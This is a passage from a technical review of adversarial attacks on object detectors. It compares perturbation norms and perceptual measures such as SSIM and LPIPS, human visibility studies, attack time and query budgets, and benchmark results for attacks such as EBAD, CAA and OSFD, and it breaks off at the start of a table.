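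DPatch has the highest PSNR in the table, although its patch is plainly visible. The patch is small, and PSNR is calculated from the error averaged over the whole image. At the default size of 40 by 40 pixels, the patch covers about 0.5 per cent of a 640×480 photograph. If its values differ from the scene behind it by about 56 levels, the PSNR is 36 dB. DPAttack also makes visible changes, but it has the lowest PSNR. The faint attacks fall between these two, so a ranking by PSNR is a poor guide to which changes a person would notice.

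DPatch's PSNR might also be lower after more training, which could produce more extreme colours. Nguyen and colleagues trained the patch for ten steps, while its designers used between 1,000 and 20,000, and their patch removed only 6.37 per cent of the detector's mAP. In the worst case, where every value in the patch changes by 255, the PSNR would be 22.8 dB.

### Why researchers still need norms

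The Lp norms (L0, L1, L2 and L∞) have practical advantages despite these problems. They take almost no time to compute, and anyone with the same two image files will get the same answer. The value of a perceptual distance such as LPIPS can change with the version of the neural network it uses. L∞ also measures the largest change to any pixel value, whereas an average can hide a large change in one place.

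Norms are also easy to enforce during an attack. A program can keep L∞ within 10 by replacing any change above 10 with 10 and any change below −10 with −10. If the limit on L2 is 6,000 and the perturbation has an L2 of 9,000, the program multiplies every change by two-thirds. Both operations give the closest perturbation that meets the limit, and the attack can repeat them after each step with little extra computation.

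Mathematical guarantees of robustness need limits of this kind. Winter and colleagues describe a defence that runs a detector on many copies of an image with random noise and takes the median of the predictions. A perturbation that is small in L2 can shift the distribution of these predictions only by a limited amount, so they can calculate how far the median could move. The guarantee then covers every perturbation within the L2 limit, including those from attacks not yet invented. It doesn't cover a harmless change that exceeds the limit, such as a slight brightening of the whole photograph.

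Researchers can also use a norm to control the strength of the attacks used in training. Winter and colleagues trained one copy of YOLOv3 on EBAD images with ε = 10 and another on images with ε = 50. Under CAA at ε = 30, the first copy had an mAP of 38.1 per cent and the second 66.8 per cent. But the stronger training lowered mAP on clean images from 75.4 to 68.7 per cent. The comparison is sound, even though other papers define ε differently, because both sets of training images came from the same attack and ε had the same meaning in each.

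## Do perceptual measures match what people see?

Two perturbations with the same norms can look very different, like the slightly brightened photograph and the grainy one in the earlier example. Researchers designed perceptual measures to reflect such differences. Winter and colleagues report two, SSIM and LPIPS, and conclude that LPIPS best indicates how visible an attack on a detector is. They did not test this conclusion with viewers. In studies with viewers, LPIPS tracked the average visibility of different attacks well, but no measure reliably predicted which individual images people would find suspicious.

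### SSIM: brightness, contrast and structure

Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. It compares the two images through a small window that moves across both of them. At each position, it calculates three terms:

luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + a) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + a)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + b) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + b)

structure = (σ₁₂ + b/2) / (σ₁σ₂ + b/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values in the original and attacked windows, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The covariance, σ₁₂, is high if the same places are bright and dark in both. The constants a and b prevent division by values near zero, and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. SSIM is the product of the three terms, averaged over all windows, and identical images score 1.

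The table applies the formula to the brightened and grainy photographs, for windows with a mean value of 120.

| Change | Plain sky (σ₁ = 2) | Grass (σ₁ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 8 to every value | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Add or subtract 8 at random | 0.51 | 0.97 |

SSIM matches everyday experience in that it barely changes when an image becomes brighter, and it penalises noise far more in the sky than in the grass, where the texture hides it. But many programs calculate SSIM on a greyscale copy of the image, so changing the colour without changing the brightness can leave the score almost the same.

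### LPIPS: differences between network features

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in 2018. It passes the two images being compared through a neural network trained to classify photographs, often AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Each layer produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, called activations, that respond to patterns such as edges and textures.

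Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple version with three steps:

1. At each position, scale the list of activations so that its squares add up to 1.
2. Subtract one image's list from the other's, add up the squared differences, and average this sum over all positions in the layer.
3. Add the averages for all layers and take the square root.

As a formula,

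LPIPS = √( Σ_l (1/n_l) Σ_p ‖g_l,p(x₁) − g_l,p(x₂)‖² )

where g_l,p(x) is the scaled list for image x at position p of layer l, and n_l is the number of positions in that layer.

Suppose a position has two activations, 3 and 4, which LPIPS scales to 0.6 and 0.8. If an attack changes them to 4 and 3, they scale to 0.8 and 0.6, and the squared differences sum to 0.08. If the attack instead doubles the original activations to 6 and 8, the scaled values stay the same, so the difference is zero. LPIPS therefore measures only changes in the relative strength of the patterns at a position.

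The original version of LPIPS multiplies the differences by weights learned from human judgements and omits the final square root. The distances also depend on the network used. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. Winter and colleagues used AlexNet and cite the original work, so their figures are probably on the original scale.

### Scores for attacks on detectors

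Winter and colleagues measured both scores on the VOC2007 test images. The table gives the means, with the standard deviation across images for LPIPS.

| Attack and setting | L∞ | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 0.86 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 0.84 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, built on Faster R-CNN | 7.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 7.0 | 0.81 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
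| PhantomSponges | 90.0 | 0.74 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 0.63 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 0.53 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 0.37 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |

OSFD makes the smallest change as measured by L∞, but its YOLOv3 version has an LPIPS of 0.20 (0.19 in the paper's text), nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues also concluded from looking at the images that OSFD is not the least visible attack.

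SSIM and LPIPS rank the eight settings in the same order. L2 gives almost the same order, with only PhantomSponges and CAA at ε = 30 swapped. The rank correlation with LPIPS, where 1 means an identical order, is about 0.98 for L2 and 0.47 for L∞. Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 may therefore be a better limit for attacks than L∞. That seems reasonable, but eight settings of four attacks are a small sample, and agreement between formulas doesn't show that people would agree with them.

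They also suggest, as a rough guide, that changes with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly perceptible and those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. They describe this guide as "purely empirical" and based it on their own viewing of the images. The caption to their sample images recommends zooming in to 300 per cent, so viewing conditions matter.

An average can also hide many images with visible changes. If the LPIPS scores for OSFD built on YOLOv3 follow a bell curve, about 11 per cent of its images are above 0.3, or roughly 500 of the 4,952 in the test set. For CAA at ε = 30, just over half would be above 0.3 and a fifth below 0.2. The true distributions are probably lopsided, because LPIPS can't be negative, so these are only estimates. Winter and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess visibility image by image. Publishing the share of images above an LPIPS threshold would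 be an easy start.

### Can people see faint perturbations?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second. One image was a photograph from ImageNet, a large classification dataset, and the other was an attacked copy. Participants then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They included pairs of identical images as a check, and participants called 4.1 per cent of these different.

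The table gives the share of attacked pairs that participants called different, for five of the seven attacks. The limits for L∞ and L2 use the 0–255 scale. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the PPGD and LPA attacks to do as much damage as possible within an LPIPS limit.

| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit of 2, 4 or 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 limit of 600, 1,200 or 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
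| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, LPIPS limit of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS limit of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated with these shares at r = 0.94, higher than any other network or measure tested. Even a network with random weights did better than L2. These results are the best evidence for using LPIPS to measure attacks, because the seven kinds tested included warping and recolouring as well as pixel noise.

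However, the correlation compares averages for whole attacks. Stronger attacks raise both LPIPS and visibility, so the averages can correlate even if LPIPS can't predict which of two images from the same attack looks worse. Attacks with the same LPIPS limit can also differ in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, participants noticed 27 per cent of LPA's changes but only 9 per cent of PPGD's (last two rows of the table). This gap may be partly because PPGD's images did not always reach the limit.

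In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people single photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been altered. Participants first saw examples of a clean image, a strongly altered one and a faintly altered one. They then judged five versions of each of ten photographs, one clean and four attacked with L∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. They nearly always missed the faintest changes, but detected a majority of those at 4 and more than 80 per cent of those at 8.

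That is twice the rate Laidlaw and colleagues found for an L∞ limit of 8, even though their participants also saw the original. The one-second exposure probably made their task harder, while Redgrave and Czajka's participants had seen examples and could compare several versions of the same bird. The attacked models also differed, since Laidlaw and colleagues attacked classifiers trained to resist each attack, which can change the pattern of the perturbation. A detection rate therefore depends on the task as well as on ε.

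Both studies suggest that the LPIPS guide of 0.2 for detectors is too generous. EBAD at ε = 10 has an LPIPS of only 0.11, but its L∞ limit is higher than 8, the limit at which most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed the changes. Its RMS change on a typical VOC photograph is about 5.6 levels. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest L2 attack, which participants noticed in 51 per cent of pairs, allows an RMS change of about 6.2 levels if the images measured 224 by 224 pixels. This comparison is rough because VOC photographs are larger and EBAD's pattern may be less conspicuous. Still, a careful viewer would probably notice the changes in many EBAD images that count as hardly perceptible under the guide.

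### Why individual images are harder to predict

The largest of these studies, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), reports much less favourable results for perceptual measures. It collected 34,600 ratings from 346 people on clean ImageNet photographs and on images from six "unrestricted" attacks, which set no limit on pixel changes but aim to keep the altered image looking natural. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

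Each participant passed a colour-blindness test and a comprehension test, then rated 50 clean and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. The last column of the table is the number of ratings divided by the number of attacked images that received at least one.

| Attack | Method | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, clean | Ratings per attacked image |
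|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 10.4 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 1.7 |

An attack counted as imperceptible only if its mean rating was within 0.2 points of the mean for clean images. All six attacks failed by a wide margin, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. The changes may be less noticeable in attacks on an ordinary classifier, because Fazlija and colleagues attacked one trained to resist small perturbations, which probably forced larger changes.

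The study then compared the average rating of each attacked image with 15 measures, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. None tracked the ratings reliably across all six attacks. TOPIQ, a newer measure based on a neural network, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings reached 0.46 for SemanticAdv, rarely exceeded 0.3 elsewhere, and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.94. Fazlija and colleagues compared images within one attack, where scores vary less than between weak and strong attacks. Their participants usually had no original to compare with, whereas LPIPS and SSIM measure the distance from an original. A red car repainted blue is far from the original but may look natural.

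Random variation in the ratings also lowers the correlations. An average of two ratings is unreliable for a single image, and SemanticAdv, the attack with the highest correlation, had nearly nine ratings per image. But AdvPP had more than ten and its correlation was still close to zero, so a shortage of ratings can't fully explain the low correlations.

Studies of attacks on detectors should ask viewers a question that matches the threat. Someone who checks a suspicious file against a stored copy does roughly what Laidlaw and colleagues' participants did. A guard watching a camera feed never sees the unaltered image, so ratings of single images are more relevant in that case.

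### Fooling the measures themselves

A neural network that measures similarity can be as vulnerable to attack as one that detects objects. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started with 12,227 sets of a reference image and two distorted copies. In every set, all the human judges had chosen the same copy as closer to the reference. They then altered that copy slightly until the measure ranked it as more distant than the other.

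Their attack lowers the ratio

r = s_other / (s_other + s_closer)

where each s is a copy's measured distance from the reference. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.2, r is 0.75, and the ranking flips once r falls below 0.5. Every measure they tested could be fooled with common attack methods, including one that changes a single pixel and needs only the measure's output. In one example, an RMS change of about 2 levels out of 255 reversed the ranking by LPIPS without visibly altering the image. Perturbations built against LPIPS also transferred to other measures.

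None of the attacks in Winter and colleagues' benchmark uses LPIPS as its objective or limit, so deliberate manipulation can't explain their scores. Manipulation could become a problem if LPIPS became the standard measure of visibility, because researchers would then have a reason to tune their attacks to score well on it. LPA already does something similar by subtracting a penalty from its objective whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit, and making the penalty ten times heavier if the result still exceeds it. Judging how visible such an attack is requires a separate measure or human viewers.

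One remedy is to calculate LPIPS on many randomly transformed copies of the two images and average the results. Ghildyal and Liu describe one such measure, E-LPIPS, which resists some attacks designed to survive such transformations. It takes more computation and doesn't solve the problem of local changes.

LPIPS averages over positions, so it can understate a conspicuous change in a small area. In the version without learned weights, a squared feature difference of 1 at 1 per cent of positions gives the same score as a squared difference of 0.01 at every position. A bright blotch on a pedestrian's coat might therefore score the same as barely visible grain across the whole image. SSIM has the same weakness because it averages over windows. Reporting the largest local difference alongside the average would reveal the blotch.

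### Does LPIPS overstate the visibility of OSFD?

LPIPS might also exaggerate some changes. If OSFD's distortion of backbone features carries over to AlexNet, LPIPS will rise whether or not a person can see the change. This is possible because earlier work, cited by Ghildyal and Liu, produced images that look alike but have a large LPIPS distance. No study in this literature appears to have tested whether this happens with OSFD.

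The existing scores are only weak evidence on whether LPIPS overstates OSFD's visibility. SSIM uses no neural network, yet it also rates OSFD as more visible than EBAD or CAA at ε = 10. But SSIM places OSFD built on YOLOv3 closer to CAA at ε = 10 than to PhantomSponges, while LPIPS places it closer to PhantomSponges. Blur from resizing may affect both scores, which makes them harder to compare. If LPIPS does overstate OSFD's visibility, the attack has a better balance of damage and visibility than the benchmark suggests.

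### Do several measures solve the problem?

Some papers report several measures. Winter and colleagues' survey lists L2 and SSIM for ShiftAttack. For an attack called LGP, it lists a weighted form of SSIM, a variant of PSNR, and FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Reporting several measures makes it harder to choose only the most flattering score. Disagreement between measures can also point to a problem, as when L∞ and LPIPS disagree for OSFD.

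Combining the measures into one score is riskier. Fazlija and colleagues ranked their six attacks on eight automated measures, gave each attack 0 to 5 points per measure, and added up the points. NCF came first with 31 out of 40, although people had rated its images as the most obviously altered. AdvPP, which people found the most convincing, came fifth with 17. Most of the eight measures compare whole sets of images, so they can miss unnatural colours in a single photograph, and adding more measures of this kind doesn't fix that.

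### What a study of detection images would need

All three human studies used classification images, which usually show one main subject. Detection datasets contain more crowded scenes, and an attack may alter a background that viewers hardly look at. The existing studies don't show whether these differences make perturbations easier or harder to notice.

A study for detectors could apply each of the eight attack settings in Winter and colleagues' benchmark to the same 200 photographs and collect 20 ratings per attacked image. If half of viewers notice the attack on an image, the standard error of that share would be about 11 percentage points. The study would need 32,000 ratings, or 640 people who each rate 50 attacked images. It would cost roughly £2,800, based on Fazlija and colleagues' figure of about £215 for a 50-person study.

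Several design choices would matter:

- **Files.** Viewers should see the saved images with a fixed zoom, including some clean photographs resized as in OSFD, as a control for blur.
- **Matched scores.** For each photograph, researchers could adjust EBAD's strength until its LPIPS equals OSFD's. If people notice OSFD less often at the same score, LPIPS overstates its visibility.
- **One version per person.** Nobody should see the same photograph twice, because the comparison could reveal the attack.
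- **Mixed sessions.** Each person should see several attacks and many clean images. In the SCOOTER study, the mean rating of clean photographs fell to 0.59 beside AdvPP's images, compared with 1.03 beside NCF's, so subtle attacks apparently made people doubt real photographs too.
- **Two questions.** One group should judge single images and another should compare them with the originals. Asking viewers to mark what looks wrong would also show whether they notice changes to objects or to the background.
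- **A test for similarity.** A study that finds no significant difference may simply be too small. To call an attack invisible, researchers need to set an acceptable difference in advance and show that the real one lies within it, as Fazlija and colleagues tried to do.

An AI model could screen the images first. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would cost about $5. GPT-4o recognised 95 per cent of the images from the NCF attack as altered, but only 29 per cent of those from the AdvPP attack. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against human ratings of the same kind of attack.

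## How should time, queries and visibility be weighed against damage?

Papers on attacks use the word "efficiency" both for the damage an attack does and for how little work it takes. Winter and colleagues use it both ways within a few lines, writing that OSFD's "efficiency" requires a lot of computation, then comparing it with the "highly-efficient" EBAD, which is faster but does less damage. Clearer terms are "attack effect" for the damage and "attack effort" for the time, computation, queries and knowledge an attack needs.

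No single weighting of time, queries and visibility against damage suits every attacker, because attackers face different limits. Someone who alters a stored photograph can wait an hour for the result. Someone who alters live video at ten frames per second has a tenth of a second per frame, and someone who probes a company's online detector may have plenty of time but only a few queries before the company notices. A sensible comparison sets limits that fit one kind of attacker and measures the damage each attack does within them. This requires units that mean the same thing for every attack, which the usual units do not.

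### Queries, iterations and seconds

An iteration is one update of the perturbation. In a white-box attack, each iteration usually takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the detector, and a backward pass, which computes how each pixel affects the loss. A query is one submission of an image to the target. Generation time is how long the attack takes to produce the finished image.

Nguyen and colleagues limited every attack to ten queries and counted each iteration of a white-box attack as one query, so TOG gets ten small steps. Cai and colleagues count a query only when EBAD tests an image on the target. Before each test, EBAD runs a complete optimisation on its surrogates. If that optimisation took 20 steps on two surrogates, EBAD would make 80 forward and backward passes before its first query, while TOG would make 20 across all ten queries.

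Time in seconds is easier to understand, but it depends on the graphics card, the detector and the settings. The table shows the average time per image in three tests. The figures from Nguyen and colleagues are for YOLOv3 with ten queries, and the figure from Cai and colleagues is their reported time per query multiplied by ten.

| Attack | Winter and colleagues, TITAN RTX (s) | Nguyen and colleagues, GTX 1080 (s) | Cai and colleagues, RTX 3090 (s) |
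|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | – | 0.85 | – |
| EBAD, one surrogate | – | 7.65 | – |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 17 | 27.27 | about 5 |
| OSFD | 44 | – | – |
| CAA | 84 | 28.55 | – |

CAA took about five times as long as EBAD in the first test and almost exactly as long in the second. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, CAA was slightly faster than EBAD (28.55 against 32.32 seconds). The graphics card can't explain these differences, since both attacks ran on the same card in each test. The settings are a more likely cause, because Winter and colleagues used each attack's defaults, while Nguyen and colleagues imposed the limit of ten. The detector also affects the time, as untargeted TOG took 3.86 seconds on Faster R-CNN, more than four times as long as on YOLOv3.

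These times also limit how much researchers can test. At the speeds Winter and colleagues reported, attacking all 4,952 VOC2007 test images once on a single graphics card would take about 23 hours with EBAD, two and a half days with OSFD and nearly five days with CAA.

### How a limit decides the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues also ran each attack with a single query. The table lists their results for Faster R-CNN, ordered by damage after one query.

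| Attack | mAP drop, one query (%) | Time (s) | mAP drop, ten queries (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, one surrogate | 24.3 | 5.10 | 22.4 | 20.03 |
| TOG, vanishing | 22.9 | 0.76 | 30.8 | 6.94 |
| DPAttack | 19.4 | 0.33 | 20.0 | 2.37 |
| TOG, untargeted | 16.9 | 0.80 | 55.6 | 3.86 |
| CAA | 6.4 | 4.18 | 16.7 | 28.55 |
| DPatch | 4.8 | 0.21 | 6.4 | 4.51 |

EBAD does the most damage with one query, and untargeted TOG comes fourth. With ten queries, untargeted TOG removes more than twice as much mAP as EBAD. Limiting time instead of queries would change the ranking again, because EBAD's single query takes longer than all ten of untargeted TOG's. An attacker with full access and four seconds per image should choose TOG.

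The ten-iteration limit disadvantages DPatch most, because its designers trained it for 1,000 to 20,000 iterations. At the speed in the table, that training would take between seven and a half minutes and two and a half hours. This is far too slow to make a new patch for every video frame, but not a problem for someone who prints one patch and uses it for months.

Nguyen and colleagues chose a limit of ten because some papers allow 5,000 to 100,000 queries, which a defender could easily notice. This is a good reason to limit queries to somebody else's system, but not the iterations of a white-box attack, which the attacker can run unobserved on a private copy of the detector. A limit on time or computation makes more sense for those iterations.

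EBAD did slightly better with one query than with ten. On YOLOv3 the gap was larger, at 25.8 against 22.0 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because EBAD's pixel changes shrink over later steps. With a single surrogate, a simpler explanation for why more queries help so little is that EBAD uses them to reweight its surrogates, and there is only one to weight. Doubling the weight of its loss changes nothing, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient.

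The measure of damage matters as well. EBAD tries to give one object a chosen label, but mAP falls by about the same amount whichever wrong label the object receives. In Cai and colleagues' tests, which used several surrogates and counted only the chosen label as a success, the success rate rose with the number of queries, mostly over the first two. Extra queries can therefore make an attack more successful even when mAP doesn't reflect the improvement.

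### Training once for many images

A universal perturbation needs no new optimisation for each image. If training takes T seconds, adding the pattern to an image takes t seconds, and the attacker uses it on N images, then

effort per image = T/N + t

Winter and colleagues give no time per image for PhantomSponges for this reason. Suppose training such a pattern took two hours. That averages about 1.5 seconds per image over the VOC2007 test set, or less than 0.07 seconds per frame over an hour of video at 30 frames per second. EBAD takes 17 seconds per image, so the universal pattern would take less total time after about 420 images. A paper should therefore report T and t separately and let readers choose N.

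Attacks that train a neural network to generate perturbations can also run quickly once trained. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which one of these, UEA, took at most 0.05 seconds per image, while DAG, R-AP and Daedalus, a fabrication attack, took between one minute and more than ten. They note that detecting fast traffic requires at least ten frames per second, so only UEA of these four could keep up. The 0.05 seconds excludes training time, and both kinds of attack need training images similar to those they will be used on.

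### Access is also a cost

Two attacks that send the same number of queries may get very different amounts of information from each query. CAA needs only labels and boxes, which any user of the detector sees. EBAD needs the target's loss, and calculating a detector's training loss normally requires its raw candidates from before NMS and the formula its developers used.

Cai and colleagues' results show how much this feedback helps. The table averages success rates over five detectors not used as surrogates, for VOC images and a pixel limit of 10.

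| Attack | Feedback from the target | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD, with fixed surrogate weights | None | 27.9 |
| CAA | Labels and boxes, up to five attempts | 27.2 |
| EBAD, complete | Loss values, up to five queries | 48.7 |

Without feedback, EBAD is about as successful as CAA. Almost all of its lead comes from repeated attempts guided by the loss. The test can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra attempts, because the version with fixed weights made only one attempt. Comparing EBAD with a version that changed its weights at random and stopped as soon as the target returned the chosen label would show how much the loss itself contributes.

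An attacker can also use surrogate models to reduce the number of queries. In a vanishing test on the ATSS detector, Cai and colleagues report that EBAD reduced mAP from 0.54 to 0.00 with ten queries. Of two older attacks, GARSDC needed 1,837 queries to reach 0.04, and PRFA needed 3,500 to reach 0.20. EBAD could do most of its computation on five surrogates, so the comparison shows that good surrogates save queries, but not that EBAD needs fewer resources overall.

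Winter and colleagues avoided the question of access by letting EBAD query only YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, which were already its surrogates. Their results on other detectors therefore measure pure transfer. This makes the comparison with OSFD fairer, but it leaves out the queries to the target detector that give EBAD most of its lead over CAA.

### Equal budgets for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has gone further in measuring effort. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 white-box attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. It gave every attack the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Limiting iterations instead would have been unfair, because some attacks restart several times or search for good settings, and so use many passes per iteration.

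A counter around the classifier recorded every pass and stopped the attack when the budget ran out. The benchmark then kept the smallest successful perturbation the attack had found. Many programs return the last one instead, which may be worse.

The score, called optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. Its calculation has five steps:

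1. For each image and attack, record the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.
2. For each attack, plot the share of images that the classifier still gets right as the permitted size ε increases. The curve starts at ρ, the accuracy on clean images, and falls faster for a stronger attack.
3. Build an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation from any attack. Let ε₀ be the size at which its curve reaches zero.
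4. Measure the area under each curve from 0 to ε₀.
5. Calculate the score as

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack)

A score of 1 means the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0 means it fooled the classifier on no image within ε₀. Averaging the scores over several classifiers gives the global optimality.

Suppose a classifier is right on four clean images, so ρ = 1. Attack A fools it with perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and 6, and attack B with 2, 1, 4 and 4 on the same images. The best attack takes the smaller size on each image, which gives 1, 1, 3 and 4, so ε₀ = 4. The areas are 2.5 for A, 2.75 for B and 2.25 for the best attack. A therefore scores 1.5/1.75, or 0.86, and B scores 1.25/1.75, or 0.71. If the attacks were ranked by success rate, the order would depend on the chosen limit. With ε = 3, A succeeds on 75 per cent of the images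 and B on 50 per cent, but with ε = 4, A stays at 75 per cent and B reaches 100 per cent.

The score depends on which attacks are in the pool, so adding a strong attack can lower the others' scores. It also doesn't count how much of the budget an attack uses, which Cinà and colleagues report separately. Passes and running time can rank attacks in opposite orders, even on the same classifiers. In one test on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0 per cent and another attack, PDPGD, scored 97.3. APGD used about 1,370 passes and PDPGD about 2,000, but APGD took more than three times as long.

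Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, the original code for APGD scored 90.9 per cent, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26. The ART version made five random starts instead of one and used up the budget before it could try smaller perturbations. But the original code isn't always better. In one ImageNet test, the original APGD code scored 39.1 per cent, and another library's version, which used a different loss by default, scored 97.

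Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. One attack's original code crashes unless every image in the batch fools the classifier after the first step, and two library versions of other attacks crash because they try to read past the end of a list. Crashes are easy to notice, but an extra restart produces a believable, misleadingly low score that a classifier's developer might take as proof of robustness. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn against using attack software without checking it, especially where regulators rely on the results.

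The warning is relevant to detectors because Nguyen and colleagues took DPatch from ART. ART's version is worth comparing with the original code, although the fault in APGD doesn't show that DPatch is faulty too.

### What would have to change for detectors?

AttackBench covers only white-box attacks on image classifiers, although its developers say the method could extend to other settings. To apply it to detectors, researchers would first have to define success for a single object, such as "no correct box remains" or "the object receives the chosen label". The score needs the smallest successful perturbation for each image, but a drop in mAP describes a whole test set. Researchers would also need a separate ranking for each goal.

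The budget would also need at least two parts, one for passes through the attacker's own models, called surrogates, and one for queries to the target. The first part would have to include passes through every surrogate, or an attack that uses five would appear to need almost no computation. Passes take longer on some detectors than on others, so the results should also include the running time and the graphics card used.

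Computing time is another problem. If one pass took 0.05 seconds, 2,000 passes on each of 5,000 images would take nearly six days for one attack on one detector. A random sample of 500 images would reduce this to about 14 hours. The horizontal axis of the curve could be a perceptual distance such as LPIPS instead of a norm.

### Damage against visibility on YOLOv3

Winter and colleagues' figures allow a simpler comparison, in which one setting dominates another if it is less visible and does at least as much damage. The table lists their eight settings from least to most visible, as measured by the LPIPS values in the paper's appendix.

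| Setting | LPIPS | mAP drop on YOLOv3 (%) | CSR drop (%) | Dominated on LPIPS and mAP by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 0.11 | 71.0 | 50.9 | – |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 0.13 | 83.8 | 56.2 | – |
| OSFD, built on Faster R-CNN | 0.17 | 70.4 | 42.8 | Both settings above |
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 0.20 | 91.3 | 70.2 | – |
| PhantomSponges | 0.23 | 16.0 | 11.4 | All four settings above |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 0.31 | 92.1 | 67.8 | – |
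| EBAD, ε = 30 | 0.40 | 74.5 | 51.0 | CAA at either ε, and OSFD built on YOLOv3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 0.62 | 76.1 | 51.4 | CAA at either ε, and OSFD built on YOLOv3 |

Four settings remain, and the choice between them depends on how much visibility the attacker can accept. Moving from EBAD to CAA at ε = 10 adds 12.8 points of damage and raises LPIPS by 0.02. Moving from there to OSFD adds 7.5 points and raises LPIPS by 0.07, while moving from OSFD to CAA at ε = 30 adds only 0.8 points and raises it by another 0.11. That last step is hardly worth taking, and if CSR replaces mAP as the measure of damage, OSFD does more damage than CAA at ε = 30 with a less visible change.

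Raising EBAD's limit from 10 to 50 makes the change to the image far more visible but lowers mAP by only five more points. This is not worthwhile on YOLOv3, where EBAD already succeeds with a faint change. PhantomSponges appears to perform worst, but neither score measures how much it slows the detector.

Dividing damage by LPIPS would give a single but misleading score. EBAD and CAA at ε = 10 would tie at about 645, while a useless attack that removed 1 per cent of the mAP with an LPIPS of 0.001 would score 1,000.

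Adding time as a third criterion makes the comparison less decisive. If EBAD takes 17 seconds at every ε, no attack in the table still dominates its stronger settings, because the attacks that do more damage with less visible changes are slower. With enough criteria, almost every attack is the best at something. Limits from a real situation, such as "under 20 seconds and an LPIPS below 0.2", narrow the choice far more, in this case to EBAD at ε = 10.

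The attacks also had different levels of access to YOLOv3. CAA, EBAD and the OSFD version built on YOLOv3 could all use its weights. The OSFD version built on Faster R-CNN could not, which largely explains why two other settings dominate it on YOLOv3. On DETR, which none of the attacks had access to, that same version dominates most of the settings in the table. It removed 93.4 per cent of the mAP, compared with 89.5 for OSFD built on YOLOv3, 54.7 for CAA at ε = 30 and 23.9 for CAA at ε = 10.

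OSFD also appears at only one pixel limit, so we can't tell from the table how its damage changes with visibility. CAA at ε = 20 removed 90.4 per cent of YOLOv3's mAP, almost as much as OSFD, but Winter and colleagues didn't report its LPIPS. If the value lies midway between those for ε = 10 and ε = 30, at about 0.22, the two attacks are nearly equal on this detector. Running each attack at four or five strengths and plotting damage against LPIPS would show which does more damage at the same visibility, with separate plots for detectors the attacker can and can't access.

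## Do benchmarks that test attacks under one protocol agree?

Four research teams have each tested attacks or detectors under a single protocol, with the same images and measures throughout. Their results agree on some broad patterns. Attacks do much less damage when transferred to a detector they were not designed for, and transferred attacks damage recent detectors less than older ones. But two of the benchmarks tested the same attacks at the same nominal strength, and their damage figures differ by a factor of three to five. Their results also differ on which attack is stronger.

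| Benchmark | Attacks | Detectors | Test images | Limits on the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
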